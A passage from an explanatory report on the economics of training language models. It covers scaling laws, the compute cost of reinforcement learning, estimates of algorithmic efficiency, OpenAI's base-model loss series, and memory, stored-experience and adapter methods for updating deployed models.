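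Whether DeepSeek-V3 follows the Chinchilla rule depends on which parameters one counts. It was trained on 400 tokens per active parameter, but 22 per total parameter. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* uses the total and concludes that the model fits the rule. But the cost of serving depends mainly on active parameters, and by that count DeepSeek trained the model on far more tokens than the optimum. The constants above can't show which count to use, because they come from models that use all their weights for every token.

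A small model also takes less compute to update, and in reinforcement learning it takes less compute both for generating answers and for training on them.

### Reinforcement learning follows a different curve

For most of this history, reinforcement learning took up little of the compute budget. DeepSeek-V3's post-training used about 0.2 per cent as many chip-hours as its pretraining. A few weeks after V3, DeepSeek released R1, a model that writes out long chains of reasoning before it answers. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) puts R1's reinforcement learning at 147,000 chip-hours, about 5 per cent of the pretraining of the underlying model.

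Loss on ordinary text is a poor measure of such training, whose purpose is to get more answers right. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, therefore measured the pass rate, the share of answers that are correct, and fitted it with an S-shaped curve:

pass rate = start + (ceiling − start) ÷ (1 + (midpoint ÷ compute)^steepness)

The midpoint is the amount of compute at which the model has made half of its eventual gain. If the steepness is 2, close to the value measured for the final method, the model has made 80 per cent of the gain at twice the midpoint and 94 per cent at four times the midpoint, so further training of the same kind adds very little.

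The study used more than 400,000 chip-hours. Most experiments trained a model with 8 billion parameters on about 52,000 mathematics problems and tested it on another 1,000. The model attempted each test problem 16 times after every 100 updates. In the largest run, the curve fitted to the first 50,000 chip-hours closely predicted the pass rates over the next 50,000. Three repeated runs gave ceilings within about 0.02 of one another.

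Different training methods led to different ceilings. Using more precise arithmetic in the model's last layer, a seemingly minor change, raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. The programs that generate answers and the programs that train on them calculate slightly different probabilities for the same token, and the size of each update depends on the ratio of those probabilities. The more precise arithmetic reduced this mismatch. In the finished method, which combines many such changes, undoing any one of them made little difference to the ceiling and mostly slowed training, so the changes partly substitute for one another.

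The method also worked best when it allowed answers from a model up to eight updates old, because the chips generating answers and the chips doing the training then did not have to wait for each other. The data therefore need not be strictly on-policy, at least for mathematics problems with answers that software can check.

Early results can mislead a developer choosing a method. Training on fewer problems per update looked better at first but led to a lower performance ceiling. Raising the limit on answer length from 14,000 to about 32,000 tokens slowed early progress but led to a higher ceiling. A developer who compared only the final scores from a short trial would have picked the worse option both times, whereas fitting a curve to each option's scores in the same trial might have revealed the ceiling it would reach.

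A better starting model helped more than most changes to the training method. Trained the same way, a mixture-of-experts model with 17 billion active parameters overtook the 8-billion-parameter model with a sixth of the reinforcement learning compute.

The formula holds the model and the training problems fixed, and the experiments used extra compute to train on the same problems again. The ceiling is therefore specific to a given model and set of problems. New problems, which a deployed model receives every day, might raise the ceiling, but the study did not test this.

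### Does reinforcement learning scale badly?

Toby Ord, a philosopher at the University of Oxford, thinks reinforcement learning will soon become too expensive to scale much further. His *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025) starts from two charts that OpenAI published for o1, its first reasoning model. They show how o1's score on AIME, a mathematics competition, rose with the amount of reinforcement learning and with the amount of computation the model used while answering. Using 100 times more computation per answer raised the score from about 20 to 80 per cent, while 100 times more reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33 to 66 per cent. At that rate, going from 20 to 80 per cent would take 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning.

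To compare this with pretraining, Ord uses outside estimates that multiplying pretraining compute by 100, roughly the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4, improves a model by the same amount as using 1,000 times as much computation per answer. If reinforcement learning needs twice as many factors of ten as computation per answer does for the same effect, matching that step would take 1,000,000 times as much reinforcement learning compute. He thinks part of the reason is how little the model learns from each attempt. Pretraining provides a correct answer for every token, while reinforcement learning may provide a single score for thousands of tokens. Ord estimates that reinforcement learning provides less than a ten-thousandth as much information per FLOP.

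Developers have been able to scale up reinforcement learning with little extra compute because they started with so little of it. If reinforcement learning uses 1 per cent as much compute as pretraining, increasing it tenfold raises the total by only 9 per cent. Once the two are equal, a tenfold increase in reinforcement learning multiplies the total by 5.5. A chart that xAI showed at the launch of Grok 4 in July 2025 suggested that the company was already using as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pretraining.

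Epoch AI's reply, *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), points out that OpenAI had removed the numbers from the horizontal axes, and that Ord had to read the slopes off a few points. Ord checked his estimate against data for o3 and GPT-5 and found it broadly consistent, but those are also OpenAI models. The last step is particularly sensitive. The figure of 1,000,000 would drop to about 32,000 if reinforcement learning needed 1.5 times as many factors of ten as computation per answer, rather than twice as many.

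The more important disagreement is whether the slope is typical of reinforcement learning in general or only of the methods of 2024. Epoch AI notes that the best method in Khatri and colleagues' study had more than twice the slope of GRPO, a widely used older method. With twice the slope, a gain that took 10,000 times the compute would take 100 times. The study's experiments were much smaller than OpenAI's, and it isn't known whether the advantage lasts at OpenAI's scale. Still, they show that a slope measured on one company's early reasoning models is weak evidence about what later methods can achieve.

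Both sides agree that models get much of the benefit from reinforcement learning by writing longer answers, which makes them more expensive to run. Epoch AI expects this extra cost to shrink, because the cost of reaching a given level of ability has been falling by very roughly five to ten times a year. On FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems, a score of about 27 per cent took 43 million output tokens with o4-mini in April 2025 and 5 million with GPT-5.2 in December. The newest and most difficult tasks are still expensive at first. Longer answers also strengthen the case for small models, because each additional token costs less on a small model.

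### GPT-4.5, GPT-5 and the balance since

OpenAI increased pretraining compute by a factor of about 1,000,000 from GPT-1 to GPT-4. GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, used roughly ten times as much as GPT-4, according to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*. OpenAI soon retired it and in August released GPT-5, which was better at many useful tasks but probably took less compute to train.

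Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) gives a simplified example. Suppose a developer spends $200 million on pretraining and $2 million on post-training, the usual proportion until late 2024. Tripling the pretraining would cost another $400 million, and tripling the post-training another $4 million. With the new reasoning methods, tripling the post-training was at least as useful. Epoch AI estimates that these methods also made it possible to match the old performance with a tenth of the pretraining, which would cut the total cost from $202 million to $22 million. The dollar amounts are illustrative, and Epoch AI thinks GPT-4.5 actually cost somewhat less than Grok 4, which it puts at about $500 million.

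Applying the new methods to GPT-4.5 should have produced a better model still, but Epoch AI thinks it would have taken OpenAI too long. Large models are slow and expensive to experiment on, OpenAI lacked enough suitable training tasks, and competitors such as Anthropic were ahead in programming. The saving applies only to the final training run, and OpenAI's total spending on research compute was on course to nearly double in 2025, to about $9 billion.

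A shortage of chips probably contributed. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* quotes an estimate by Josh You of Epoch AI that OpenAI had around 500,000 chips at the start of 2025. If GPT-5 had continued the earlier pattern, its pretraining would have needed about 10^27 FLOP, enough to occupy around half of those chips for three months. The Transformer article relies heavily on Epoch AI's account, so the two are not independent. The analysis firm SemiAnalysis goes further, claiming that o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series all started from the same pretrained model, GPT-4o. If so, 18 months of progress in OpenAI's main models came from post-training alone.

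Epoch AI expected the balance to shift back once post-training was no longer cheap, and predicted that GPT-6 would take more training compute than GPT-4.5. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, but there appears to be no reliable public figure for its training compute, so the prediction remains unconfirmed. Josh You expected the first new pretraining run of 10^27 FLOP in 2027.

The clearest disclosure of 2026 comes from Cursor, a smaller company. *Introducing Composer 1.5* (2026) states that Cursor increased reinforcement learning twentyfold on the same pretrained model, and that post-training used more compute than pretraining. By contrast, the extended reinforcement learning run for Olmo 3.1 was only about 12 per cent as large as its pretraining. Other evidence of a general shift comes from *Most AI Training Is Moving To Reinforcement Learning, Scale AI Says* (Kantrowitz,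 2026), which reports that Scale AI, a supplier of training data to Google DeepMind and Meta, now works mostly on reinforcement learning. However, this reflects what developers buy from one supplier, and a company can spend most of its data budget on reinforcement learning while still using most of its chips for pretraining.

Cursor also spends compute on pretraining. For Composer 2, it continued the pretraining of Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, on a mixture of text that emphasised code, before starting large-scale reinforcement learning. Rush writes in *A technical report on Composer 2* that a lower pretraining loss led to better performance after reinforcement learning, which fits Khatri and colleagues' result with the larger model. Cursor's frequent updates from user feedback belong to the reinforcement learning part of the budget. If the starting model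 limits what reinforcement learning can achieve, a company that updates its model every few hours will still have to pay for more pretraining or a better base model from time to time.

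## Measuring how fast training is getting cheaper

A company that has to buy a better base model from time to time will want to know how quickly the price is falling. Published estimates range from less than twofold to sixtyfold a year, mainly because they measure different things.

### What to hold fixed

Algorithmic efficiency is how little compute a training method needs to reach a given level of performance. To measure its growth, researchers pick a level, find how much training compute it took in an earlier and a later year, and spread the ratio over the years between:

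yearly gain = (compute needed then ÷ compute needed now)^(1 ÷ years)

If a result that took 10^24 FLOP takes 10^23 two years later, the yearly gain is a factor of √10, or about 3.2. This figure leaves out cheaper chips, which lower the price of each FLOP. It also doesn't directly measure the price of using a finished model, which can fall at a different rate.

Nanochat, a training program that OpenAI co-founder Andrej Karpathy publishes with its full code, is a small example that anyone can check. In January 2026, he reported that it could match GPT-2, OpenAI's best model of 2019, after about three hours of training on eight Nvidia H100 chips. He compared the models on CORE, a combined score on 22 language tests. At $3 per chip-hour, the training cost $73. He estimated that training the original GPT-2 took a week on 32 of Google's TPU v3 units at $8 an hour each, or $43,000.

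The cost therefore fell about 590-fold in seven years, or 2.5-fold a year. Some of this came from better chips. If a dollar bought 43 per cent more compute each year, as Epoch AI's growth rates imply for the period since 2020, the compute needed fell only about 1.7-fold a year (2.5 ÷ 1.43). The $73 also leaves out some costs, such as the cost of selecting the training data. FineWeb-Edu, the collection of web pages that nanochat trained on, was selected using quality ratings from a 70-billion-parameter model.

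In a contest called the NanoGPT speedrun, volunteers compete to train a small model to a fixed loss as fast as possible on the same hardware, eight H100s. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, 82 improvements since May 2024 have cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two. That is a 33-fold speedup in roughly two years, or nearly sixfold a year. But programs can also get faster by keeping the chips busier without doing less arithmetic, and contestants tune everything to one tiny model.

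### The historical rate of about three

The most widely cited estimate comes from *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024), which uses more than 200 measurements of how well models from 2012 to 2023 predicted standard collections of text. The researchers fitted a scaling law with an added term for time, which treats a newer model as if it had more parameters and more data than it does. They found that the compute needed to reach a given loss halved about every eight months, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly five to 14 months. Halving every eight months means the compute needed falls by a factor of 2.8 each year, and the interval gives a range of 1.8 to 5.3.

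This is an average over a period that includes the invention of the transformer, the network design behind today's large language models, so it describes the period as a whole better than it describes any particular year since.

Loss on a standard text misses improvements from post-training, while benchmarks are informative only for a few years, because early models fail every question and later ones answer nearly all of them. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, December 2025) gets around the second problem by placing models and tests on one scale. Each model has a capability, and each benchmark has a difficulty and a steepness:

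expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−steepness × (capability − difficulty)))

Many models have scores on several of the tests, so the fit can compare two models that have no test in common. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index uses this method. To estimate efficiency from these scores, the researchers also need to know how much the score rises with extra compute, so they can attribute the rest of the rise to better methods. Their estimates of the yearly efficiency gain are higher than the 2024 figure but broadly consistent with it. Part of the difference may come from post-training, which raises benchmark scores without making a model better at predicting ordinary text.

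### Gains that appear only at large scale

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to find out which inventions had produced the historical gain. They took their estimate of the total gain from Ho and colleagues, who put it at about 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023, or 2.5-fold a year. They then trained small models with and without the main innovations of the period. Together these innovations explained less than a factor of 10, and a survey of other published improvements added another factor of less than 10, which left more than 99 per cent of the estimated gain unexplained.

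Most of it turned up when they varied the amount of compute. The transformer replaced the LSTM, an older design that reads text one token at a time, and its advantage grew with scale. Suppose the part of the loss that training can remove shrinks as C^−p with the old design and as C^−q with the new one, where q is larger and C is compute as a multiple of the point at which the two perform equally. To match the new design, the old one needs C^(q/p) units of compute, so

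efficiency gain = C^(q/p − 1)

If q is 20 per cent larger than p, the gain is 2.5-fold at a hundred times the starting scale and 16-fold at a million times. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated their measurements in this way and could account for a 6,930-fold gain, most of it from the move to transformers. Their explanation depends on extrapolation because nobody has trained an LSTM with the compute of a modern frontier model.

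So no single rate applies to everyone. A university group that trains small models has seen much slower progress than the historical average suggests. *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (Patel and Han, 2026) measured this small-scale progress by training models with every combination of one year's recipe and one year's text collection from 2019 to 2025. The largest runs used 10^19 FLOP, which would cost about $22 at the utilisation and price assumed earlier for DeepSeek-V3. Patel and Han could not compare losses fairly across models trained on different text, so they used ten relatively easy benchmarks and repeated the runs to reduce noise.

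At that scale, better data reduced the compute needed by a factor of 12.0 and better models by 3.7. If the two multiply, the total reduction is 44-fold in six years, or 1.9-fold a year, close to the rate for nanochat after allowing for chips. If data contributes this much, progress would depend more on buying, filtering and generating text. But the experiment cannot show whether the same split holds for frontier models, which use about a million times as much compute and might benefit more from changes in design.

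A company can also overstate its progress in algorithms when a method's advantage grows with scale. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, illustrates this with made-up numbers, in which a mixture-of-experts design might save 10 per cent of the compute at 10^20 FLOP but make training four times as efficient at 10^25 FLOP. If a company compares today's method with one from ten years ago, at today's scale, it counts the whole accumulated advantage as progress in algorithms, although much of it appeared only because the company bought more chips. The distortion is small if the company compares methods every few months, because scale hardly changes between measurements. Davidson guesses that AI companies make these frequent comparisons, and asks them to publish the data that would settle it.

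### Catching up costs less than going first

Developers behind the frontier want to know how cheaply they can match an existing model. That cost falls much faster than the cost of the compute a frontier developer needs for its next, better model.

*Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year* is an analysis from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the risks of advanced AI. It estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls 16-fold to 60-fold a year. The analysis groups models by score and tracks how the cost of reaching each group falls. For three of the groups, the cost fell by 1.22, 1.41 and 1.22 powers of ten a year, or about 17-fold to 26-fold.

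One reader replied that such figures were plausible for the cost of reaching a benchmark score but overstated progress in algorithms. Newer developers may train specifically for the tests, the questions may leak into training data, and newer models are more likely to have had reasoning training. These are good reasons to treat the MIRI figure as a measure of how much the cost of reaching a given score has fallen. A model built for a sixtieth of the cost could get the same score and still be worse at work the benchmark did not cover.

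Followers also save through distillation, in which a developer trains one model, the student, on the output of another, the teacher. When the developer can see the teacher's probabilities, the student can learn from all of them at once by minimising

−Σ p_teacher(token) × ln p_student(token)

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. After "she ordered a", an ordinary text supplies one continuation, while the teacher supplies probabilities for coffee, pizza and every alternative. Outsiders usually cannot see the probabilities of a closed model, so they train on its written answers instead. These still contain worked solutions that the student would otherwise have to find by trial and error.

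DeepSeek compared the two routes in its *DeepSeek-R1* paper (2025), using a 32-billion-parameter model from the Chinese company Alibaba. After large-scale reinforcement learning, the model solved 47.0 per cent of the problems in the 2024 AIME mathematics competition. When DeepSeek instead finetuned the same starting model on about 800,000 examples, most of them written with R1, it solved 72.6 per cent. DeepSeek concluded that distillation was cheaper and more effective for small models, but that surpassing the best existing models might still require stronger base models and more reinforcement learning.

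Much of the gap between the estimates depends on whether they count the compute used to train the teacher. If a teacher took 10^25 FLOP to train and a student trained on its outputs reaches the same score with 10^23, the measured saving is a factor of 100, but nobody could have trained the student this way before the teacher existed. The saving helps a company catch up to the teacher, but doesn't help one that needs to train a better teacher.

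| Estimate | What stays fixed | Yearly fall | What else the figure includes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han, 2019–2025 | ten easy benchmarks | about 1.9-fold in compute | better data |
| nanochat, 2019–2026 | GPT-2's score on 22 tests | 2.5-fold in dollars | cheaper chips, better data |
| Ho and colleagues, 2012–2023 | loss on standard texts | about 3-fold in compute | gains that depend on scale |
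| NanoGPT speedrun, 2024–2026 | loss, chips and training text | nearly 6-fold in time | better use of chips |
| MIRI | benchmark scores | 16- to 60-fold in cost | distillation, training aimed at tests |

A figure near three is the most defensible in the table for planning a frontier model, though the evidence behind it ends in 2023. The higher figures are more useful for guessing how soon a competitor will offer last year's abilities cheaply.

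### Magic's claim of a tenfold gain

Companies sometimes report much faster progress in their own work. Magic, a small company that builds coding models, claimed in *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (September 2026) that its training recipe is more than ten times as efficient as those of the leading open-weight base models.

Magic measured loss in bits per byte, which allows comparison between models that cut text into tokens differently:

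bits per byte = total penalty over the text ÷ (ln 2 × number of bytes)

A Magic model trained with 1.58 × 10^23 FLOP and the base version of DeepSeek V4 Pro both scored 0.202 on private code. The 6ND rule puts the DeepSeek model's training compute at 9.67 × 10^24 FLOP, about 60 times as much. Magic estimated a 48-fold compute advantage by fitting a curve to its own runs. It says training its model cost about $0.5 million, which is believable because that implies fewer FLOP per dollar than DeepSeek reported for V3.

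The advantage varies widely with the type of text. Against the same DeepSeek model, it was 21-fold on mathematics papers, 120-fold on computer science papers and 127-fold on worked solutions to mathematics problems. Magic chose to give less weight to subjects such as local news and sport, so part of its advantage on code and research may come from specialisation. A developer of general-purpose models might not want to make the same choice.

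As a precaution, Magic also removed from these tests any documents that resembled its training data, and it prepared the tests with different software than it used for its training text. Another company, Fireworks, checked the results for the open models. But nobody outside Magic has confirmed the results for its own model, because the company has not released the model and much of the test material is private.

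A later test shows that equal loss does not guarantee equal performance. After a short course of reinforcement learning, the Magic model that had matched DeepSeek V4 Pro's loss on code solved 31 per cent of a private set of competition problems, while DeepSeek's finished model solved 65 per cent. DeepSeek had presumably done far more reinforcement learning, so the gap does not refute the pretraining claim. A Magic model with ten times the pretraining compute solved 72 per cent.

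Magic says it found many changes that improved tiny models but did nothing for large ones. So it tests each idea on three models that span a hundredfold range of compute, and keeps it only if the fitted curve suggests it will help at scale. This is a sensible response to the problem Gundlach and colleagues identified. Magic reports that its present recipe is 505 times as efficient as its own from late 2024, but the older recipe was about a tenth as efficient as Kimi K2's, so a good deal of the gain was catching up. By Magic's account, two newer models from larger companies, Kimi K3 and Meta's Muse Spark, are 2.5 and 3.3 times as efficient as Kimi K2. Kimi K2 came out in July 2025, so these gains are close to the historical rate.

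### OpenAI's record of 13 base models

Frontier companies had rarely published comparable measurements across generations of their models. On 22 November 2026, OpenAI published such measurements in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, by its chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, as part of a proposal to base limits on development partly on loss. *Perplexity and Intelligence* gives the log-perplexity of 13 base models, from GPT-3.5 onwards, on a fixed set of code from the company's codebase that OpenAI held out of training.

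The table below combines figures from the post and from IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese news report on Anthropic's reply. The third column converts each loss L into e^−L, a typical probability for the right token. The last column is Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which also reflects post-training.

| Model | Log-perplexity | Typical probability | Capability score |
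|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 37% | not given |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 40% | not given |
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 40% | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 40% | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 41% | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 42% | 137 |
| model behind OpenAI's 2026 mathematics results | about 0.76 | 47% | not given |

*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for the research organisation METR, fits two straight lines to the series. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, seven times as fast. The fit excludes OpenAI's newest internal model.

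The first line is a rough summary of a period of uneven progress. GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5 by 0.08, more than the line shows for the next three years combined. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-5.2 scored about the same as GPT-4 had almost three years earlier. Loss began to improve again with GPT-5.3. The second line covers only about nine months, so it is weak evidence about how long the faster pace will last.

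The identical losses of GPT-4o and o1 fit SemiAnalysis's claim that OpenAI built several generations of reasoning models on one pretrained model.

### From falling loss to efficiency

OpenAI's chart has dates on its horizontal axis. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, welcomes the data as evidence that pretraining still improves, but would like to see the same data plotted against training FLOP. Without that plot, readers can't tell whether the gains came from better methods or larger budgets. Efficiency could even have risen sharply during a flat stretch, if OpenAI had reached the same loss with far fewer chips.

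A rough calculation shows how much remains open. Effective compute is actual compute multiplied by the gain in efficiency. With the corrected Chinchilla constants, the part of the loss above the unavoidable minimum E shrinks as C^−0.178, which is the reduction of about a third for every tenfold increase. Turning this around gives

rise in effective compute = ((old loss − E) ÷ (new loss − E))^(1 ÷ 0.178)

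OpenAI does not know E for its codebase. A fall in loss from 0.90 to 0.76 means effective compute rose about 4-fold if E is 0.3, 11-fold if it is 0.5 and 34-fold if it is 0.6. The exponent comes from much older models and different text, so these figures illustrate the uncertainty and are not estimates for OpenAI.

Even the middle figure, an 11-fold rise, could have very different explanations. If OpenAI's compute per model grew 5-fold, the industry's usual yearly growth, the remaining 2.2-fold came from better efficiency. If the company made up for two years of postponed growth at once, its compute grew 25-fold, which would explain the fall in loss without any gain in efficiency.

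The LessWrong user gw (2026) argues for something close to the second explanation in *gw's Shortform*, noting that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. The company's president, Greg Brockman, described the base model nicknamed Spud as two years of research coming to fruition together. Spud dates from about March 2026, close to the bend in METR's plot. OpenAI could then have used chips it already had for several larger runs in quick succession. gw does not claim to know that this happened, but thinks METR should have treated it as the default explanation.

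OpenAI's account is consistent with this. In a footnote, it attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term investments in research and compute and less to automation, though AI did contribute to the design of its most recent models. OpenAI does not separate the effect of research from that of compute, which an estimate of efficiency would require. The series is good evidence that OpenAI's base models improved quickly in 2026, but it does not establish that training them became cheaper at a faster rate.

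### Is the acceleration an artefact?

Some critics doubt even the improvement, or at least its size. The test set is one company's private code, and a developer who trains on more code can lower the loss on code without making the model better at everything else. Raschka mentions the share of code in the training mix among the unglamorous choices that still produce gains. OpenAI acknowledges that the choice of dataset matters and says code would be a poor measure of GPT-2 and GPT-3, given their training data. It used its codebase because its researchers now rely most on those numbers.

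Tokenizers can also distort the series. Mowshowitz reports a concern that OpenAI's figures may not correct for its switch to a new tokenizer with GPT-4o. The new tokenizer has a vocabulary about twice as large and tends to split text into fewer, longer tokens. Suppose a model has a loss of 0.90 per token on a file of 1,000 old tokens, for a total loss of 900. If the new tokenizer splits the same file into only 900 tokens, an equally good model has a loss of 1.00 per token. Without a correction, the models after GPT-4 would therefore look worse than they were, which could account for part of the flat stretch. The switch would not explain the steep fall in 2026 unless OpenAI later changed to shorter tokens. Publishing the series in bits per byte would remove the doubt.

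Toby Ord, who questioned the scaling of reinforcement learning, has also suggested that the shape of the graph could be a measurement artefact. Mowshowitz thinks this is unlikely but possible, partly because OpenAI admits that it held out only a small amount of data. A small test set makes individual values less reliable. But random error alone is unlikely to explain a fall as large as the one from 0.90 to 0.76, because all the models predict the same text, so unusually easy or difficult files affect every score.

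In response, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer and lead author on the 2020 scaling-law paper, published the company's own loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). That curve also falls over time, which supports the view that pretraining is still improving. However, it cannot be used to confirm the size of OpenAI's acceleration because the two companies use different models and data.

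He also stresses that loss misses the effects of reinforcement learning. IT之家 reports his example of Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet, which had almost the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 130, 133 and 140. In the table above, GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scores 12 points lower on capability. A company that relied on loss alone would conclude that OpenAI had made almost no progress between GPT-4o and o3, so loss can understate efficiency gains as well as overstate them.

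### Why spending rises anyway

If methods improve threefold each year and a dollar buys 43 per cent more compute each year, the cost of a given performance falls 4.3-fold a year. A $100 million model would then cost $23 million to match after one year and about $5 million after two. Over the same two years, at Epoch AI's growth rate of 3.5-fold a year, the cost of a frontier model would rise from $100 million to $1.2 billion.

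A developer with a fixed budget could still increase its effective compute 4.3-fold a year. But a rival that follows the industry trend uses five times as much actual compute each year, so with the same methods its effective compute grows 15-fold. The first developer would need nearly two years to make the progress that its rival makes in one. Developers remain under pressure to spend more even as their methods improve, because competitors soon have similar methods and can combine them with larger budgets. If some methods work best at large scale, as Gundlach and colleagues found, efficiency gains also increase the benefit of buying more chips.

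The research that finds these savings is also expensive. METR estimated that each one-percent speedup in the NanoGPT contest took about 16 hours of human work, worth about $2,500. At that rate, a 33-fold speedup takes about 350 such steps and nearly $900,000 of labour, for a model that now costs less than a dollar to train. According to The Decoder, METR considers the cost per step very uncertain, and most of the contestants' time went into ideas that did not work. The research pays off only because developers can reuse the results in much larger models.

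The cost of one model can stay moderate while a company's total spending climbs. According to IT之家, Kaplan disclosed that most of the Claude models released in 2026 used less than 10^26 FLOP each, and many used much less. On chips like those used for DeepSeek-V3, at 25 per cent utilisation and $2 per chip-hour, 10^26 FLOP would cost about $225 million. The true cost could be higher where reinforcement learning kept the chips less busy. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter alone, which covered experiments and serving customers as well as final training runs.

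Continual updates benefit from some of these savings. If better methods let a model do the same job at a third of the size, updating it on the same number of tokens also costs a third as much. Collecting users' reactions and testing each new version do not automatically get cheaper.

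## Choosing how a deployed model takes in new experience

A developer can make a deployed model use past experience without training it. For example, when the programmer who corrected a function name asks about that function again, the developer's system only has to give the model a note of her correction. Training is more useful when the experience is hard to put into words, or when it should change how the model behaves for everyone. The options run roughly from cheapest to most expensive.

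| Option | What changes | Main cost | How to undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notes and retrieved memory | text in a database | longer prompts | delete the note |
| Stored experience that shifts choices | a database of past actions and how well they worked | scoring and looking up past actions | delete the records |
| Adapter | a small set of added weights | about two thirds of the arithmetic of full training | remove the adapter |
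| Full-weight update | every weight in the model | full training on the new data, then tests | go back to an earlier checkpoint |
| Design that learns while running | some of the weights, during use | special training before release | reset or remove the changed weights |

### Notes and retrieved memory

Software searches saved summaries or transcripts for entries related to a new request and adds them to the context, as with the notes that Claude stores. The only extra computation for the model is processing these entries, which takes about 2 FLOP per active parameter per token. For a 500-token note and a model with 32 billion active parameters, this is 3.2 × 10^13 FLOP, which costs less than a hundredth of a cent at the chip price and utilisation assumed earlier. The model repeats this computation each time it processes the note, but 30 million repetitions would use about as much compute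 as one of the full-weight updates worked out below.

*Just-In-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2026) compared several kinds of memory on WebArena, which tests models on tasks on realistic websites, such as a shop, a forum and a map. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash tried each task five times. Without memory, it succeeded on 36.3 per cent of the final attempts. With transcripts of earlier attempts in its context, it succeeded on 43.0 per cent, and with written reflections on those attempts, on 42.1 per cent. The transcripts raised the cost of the experiment from $200 to $230.

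Notes can also hurt performance. On the map site, reflections lowered the final success rate from 31 to 27 per cent, a drop the researchers attribute to misleading advice. Models tend to overlook details in a very long context, so adding more notes doesn't always help.

### Stored experience that shifts choices

Li and colleagues' own method, Just-In-Time Reinforcement Learning, also stores past attempts, but uses them to adjust the model's choices directly. After each attempt, a language model scores every step. On WebArena the scores run from −3 for a clearly harmful step to +3 for a clearly useful one. The software records the situation, the action and the return, which is the step's score plus the scores of later steps, with less weight on the more distant ones. In a new situation it looks up similar records and calculates

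advantage of an action = average return after that action − average return after all actions in similar situations

new score = old score + β × advantage

The old score is the one the original model gives the action, and the probability of choosing an action is proportional to e^score. The constant β sets how much experience can change the old score. Li and colleagues prove that this rule gives the best trade-off between a high expected advantage and staying close to the original model's probabilities.

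In one task, the model had to find customer reviews, which were under the "Marketing" menu of a shop's administration site. It scored the "Catalog" menu at 0.90 and Marketing at 0.70, so with only these two options it would have chosen Catalog 55 per cent of the time. Without any change to the model's weights, stored experience changed the scores to 0.40 for Catalog and 1.40 for Marketing, which would lower the chance of choosing Catalog to 27 per cent.

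The method raised Gemini's final success rate on WebArena from 36.3 to 51.4 per cent, and the experiment cost $290. Most of the improvement came from finding the right records. On two of the five sites, the researchers put the same records into the prompt without changing the scores, and this still produced about 70 and 83 per cent of the gain.

Li and colleagues also claim to beat weight training at less than a thirtieth of the cost, but their main comparison is between Gemini and a trained version of Llama 3.1 70B, an older open model from Meta. An appendix compares the two methods using the same Llama model and training tasks. Llama solved 12.7 per cent of new tasks without any learning, 40.9 per cent with stored experience and 46.1 per cent after weight training. The stored experience cost $200 and the weight training $9,900, so weight training cost about fifty times as much and raised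 the success rate by about five more percentage points.

Memory has a bigger advantage when experience is scarce. On the text adventure game Zork 1, a 32-billion-parameter model using stored experience averaged 42.1 points over 50 games. The best weight-training run on the same model averaged 40.7 but needed 3,200 games. (The paper compares this result with a score of 53.0, which its main results give for Gemini.)

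The method can only choose among actions the model proposes, three at a time in these experiments, so reweighting cannot select the right action if the model never proposes it. The method also depends on the language model that scores the steps. If that model scores a bad action too highly, the method is more likely to choose that action next time.

### Adapters

An adapter is a small set of added weights that a developer trains while the original weights stay fixed. The most common type is LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation. A layer's weights form a large table of numbers, or matrix, W. LoRA leaves W alone and adds the product of two thin matrices:

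adapted weights = W + γ × B × A

where γ is a fixed scaling factor. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains 16.8 million numbers. B can be a single column of 4,096 numbers and A a single row of 4,096, and their product still changes every entry of W. Such an adapter has rank 1. Higher ranks use more columns and rows and can represent more complicated changes.

*LoRA Without Regret* (2025), published by Thinking Machines, a company that offers model-training tools, tests when adapters do as well as training every weight. In one experiment, the researchers used reinforcement learning to train Llama 3.1 8B on mathematics problems. A rank-1 adapter with 3 million parameters, about 0.04 per cent of the model's size, matched the accuracy of full training within the noise in the results. A larger experiment with another 8-billion-parameter model and harder problems gave a similar result.

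A tiny adapter is sufficient because reinforcement learning supplies very little information, which Ord counts against the method. The training used about 10,000 problems with 32 attempts at each. If each attempt provides one bit of information, right or wrong, the adapter had about 320,000 bits to learn and about ten times as many parameters to store them in.

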